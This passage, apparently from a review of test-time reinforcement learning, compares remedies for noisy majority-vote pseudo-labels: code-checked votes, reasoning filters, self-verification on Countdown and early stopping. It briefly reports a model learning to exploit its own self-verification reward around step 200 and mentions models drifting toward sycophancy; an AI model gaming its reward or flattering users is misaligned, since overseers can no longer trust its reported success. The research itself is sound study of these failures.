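*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds an outside check to the vote. A language model translates each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets extra votes, usually for a total of five. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL.

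In the restaurant example, 96 has five votes and 108 has three. If the checker verifies one of the solutions that reach 108 and none that reach 96, then 108, the correct answer, wins seven votes to five. This remedy can therefore overturn a wrong majority if at least one sample is right.

Running code can also confirm the mistake, because the checker is given the solution when it writes the program. A program that copies a solution without the appetizer will add 80 and 16 and get 96. If this happened for all five wrong solutions, they would have 25 votes, compared with only 15 for three verified solutions reaching 108. Running code catches arithmetic slips better than it catches misunderstandings of the question.

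The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Most gains were a few percentage points. The largest was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. A checker that couldn't run code produced about half of that gain, raising accuracy to 18.3%. The model reached only 16.7% when it acted as its own checker with code, although two other models gained almost as much from checking themselves as from a separate checker.

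The checker doesn't need to be very accurate. Fewer than 40% of the solutions that one small checker approved were right, and it missed about half of the right ones the mathematics model produced. Giving approved solutions extra votes still helped because a right solution was more likely than a wrong one to receive them, which is also the condition for a judge to be useful. Discarding every unverified solution worked less well than giving verified ones more votes. With a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters, the labels became less stable than those from an ordinary vote.

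On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, the checker translated claims into formal constraints for a solver. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain TTRL lowered it to 48.6%. But a solver given the right constraints can solve the puzzle itself, so this check comes close to supplying the correct answer.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

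To keep out solutions that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a stricter filter called Verified Self-Improvement. A program keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

1. The final answer matches the known correct answer.
2. At least 80% of the arithmetic steps that the program can read are right when it recalculates them.
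3. No named quantity changes sharply between distant steps without explanation.
4. The numbers make sense, so that a count of people, for example, is a non-negative whole number.

The first check requires a correct answer for every training question, so this method can address unsound reasoning but not missing labels.

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds, sampling eight solutions for each of 7,473 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. The training data did not include MATH-500.

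| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5 | 45.5 |
| One at random per question | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Those matching the majority vote | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Those with the correct answer | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Those that pass all four checks | 91.0 | 51.2 |

Replacing majority votes with correct answers added only 0.7 points on GSM8K and lowered accuracy on MATH-500. Adding the reasoning checks brought a further 5.2 points on GSM8K. The checks rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang describes these as lucky guesses, but some may be sound. For example, a solution in which the model corrects an earlier mistake could fail the second or third check.

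Part of the improvement may again come from the model learning to finish its solutions within the token limit. This model reasons at length, and Zhang capped solutions at 1,536 tokens when generating training data and 2,048 in the tests. The results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

The checks would miss some unsupported steps. The restaurant solution with the invented service charge would probably pass, because its arithmetic is correct, its numbers are sensible and its final answer is right. If the correct answer weren't known, the original mistake could pass too, since 80 plus 16 is 96. When the model has misread the question, recalculating the steps can't replace comparing the final answer with the correct one.

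### Self-verification on problems that are easy to check

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25, one way to reach 49 is 4 × 6 + 25. Finding an expression can take many attempts, but checking it takes a few calculations. Majority voting is awkward in Countdown because several different expressions can be right.

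He and colleagues used Countdown to test self-verification, in which the model writes a solution and then judges whether it is correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 4,000 problems, using the model's verdict as the reward. Both models became more accurate than they did when rewarded for low entropy, one of the signals that had led to repetition in earlier runs. The experiment didn't include majority voting.

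Around step 200, the model's verdicts on its own answers became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checking. They then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while true accuracy on the problems kept rising. The rising accuracy is encouraging because a model that was only gaming the reward would not have solved more problems.

The ability to follow instructions made a large difference. The instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model started above 60% and rose to more than 80% with either of two verifier prompts. The base model improved with only one of them.

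He and colleagues group self-verification with external rewards, but the verdicts still come from the model. They are more reliable because Countdown answers are easier to check than to find. A model that can't find an expression for 49 may still correctly verify that 4 × 6 + 25 equals 49, so it can reward a rare right answer that a majority vote would miss. An ordinary program can check Countdown answers with less compute and no mistakes, so the experiment is mainly a test of the principle.

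### A few correct labels for deciding when to stop

Training on votes often helps before it does harm, so a developer can try to stop in time. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small validation set of questions with correct answers out of training, testing the model on it regularly, and saving the version that scores best.

A small labeled validation set is enough to detect a collapse. If a model solves 40 of 100 validation questions at its peak and 5 after collapsing, the drop is obvious. Those 100 questions need less than 1% as many answers as labeling all 17,398 DAPO problems would. Finding the exact peak is harder, because a difference of two or three questions between checkpoints could easily be chance.

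Early stopping preserves the gains from voting but doesn't extend them. Stopping Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run at its peak would have avoided the collapse, but the model would still have performed well below the copy trained on correct answers.

A validation set can also miss errors on the training questions. In He and colleagues' run on 32 mostly mislabelled questions, scores on other tests rose, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop. Similarly, a validation set of mathematics problems won't show whether a model is becoming more sycophantic, so developers need to include examples of any behaviour they want to protect.

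Developers can also use a small labelled set to choose a method's settings, and several of these remedies seem to need one. Lin, Kuai and colleagues acknowledge that settings tuned on one dataset may work badly on another. The tool-checking experiments compared vote weights by their accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the tests in the main results. Both methods train without correct answers, but their developers needed correct answers to choose the settings.

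### Costs and differences between studies

Most changes to the vote or the update add little computation. TTRL-Guard increased the time per training step by 3.8% for Llama and reduced it by 29.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, because it skipped many updates. Checking each solution with code used 61% more tokens than TTRL for the same 64 samples. With only 16 samples, though, the method used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 and still scored higher on AIME 2024 (20.0% compared with 15.8%). Zhang's arithmetic checks took about ten minutes of CPU time per round, but writing the correct answers would take far more work if a dataset didn't already include them.

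Code and arithmetic checks only work on solutions that a program can recalculate. None of these trials covers advice, essays or other open-ended requests. A validation set could cover such requests if people rated the answers.

The remedies can't be ranked by their published gains, because the studies report conflicting results for plain TTRL. Three of them trained the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on MATH-500. The table shows their results in percent.

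| Remedy tested | Before training | Plain TTRL | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL-Guard | 43.9 | 52.1 | 57.3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 40.3 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Votes weighted by code | 43.9 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

Plain TTRL's accuracy varies by 9.5 points across the studies, more than any of the three remedies added. TTRL-Guard appears to have the largest gain, but its final accuracy is lower than plain TTRL's in the tool-checking study. Differences in training length, limits on solution length and the choice of checkpoint could all contribute to this variation. Each method's developers ran its trials, mostly on models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and no independent study has compared the remedies under the same conditions.
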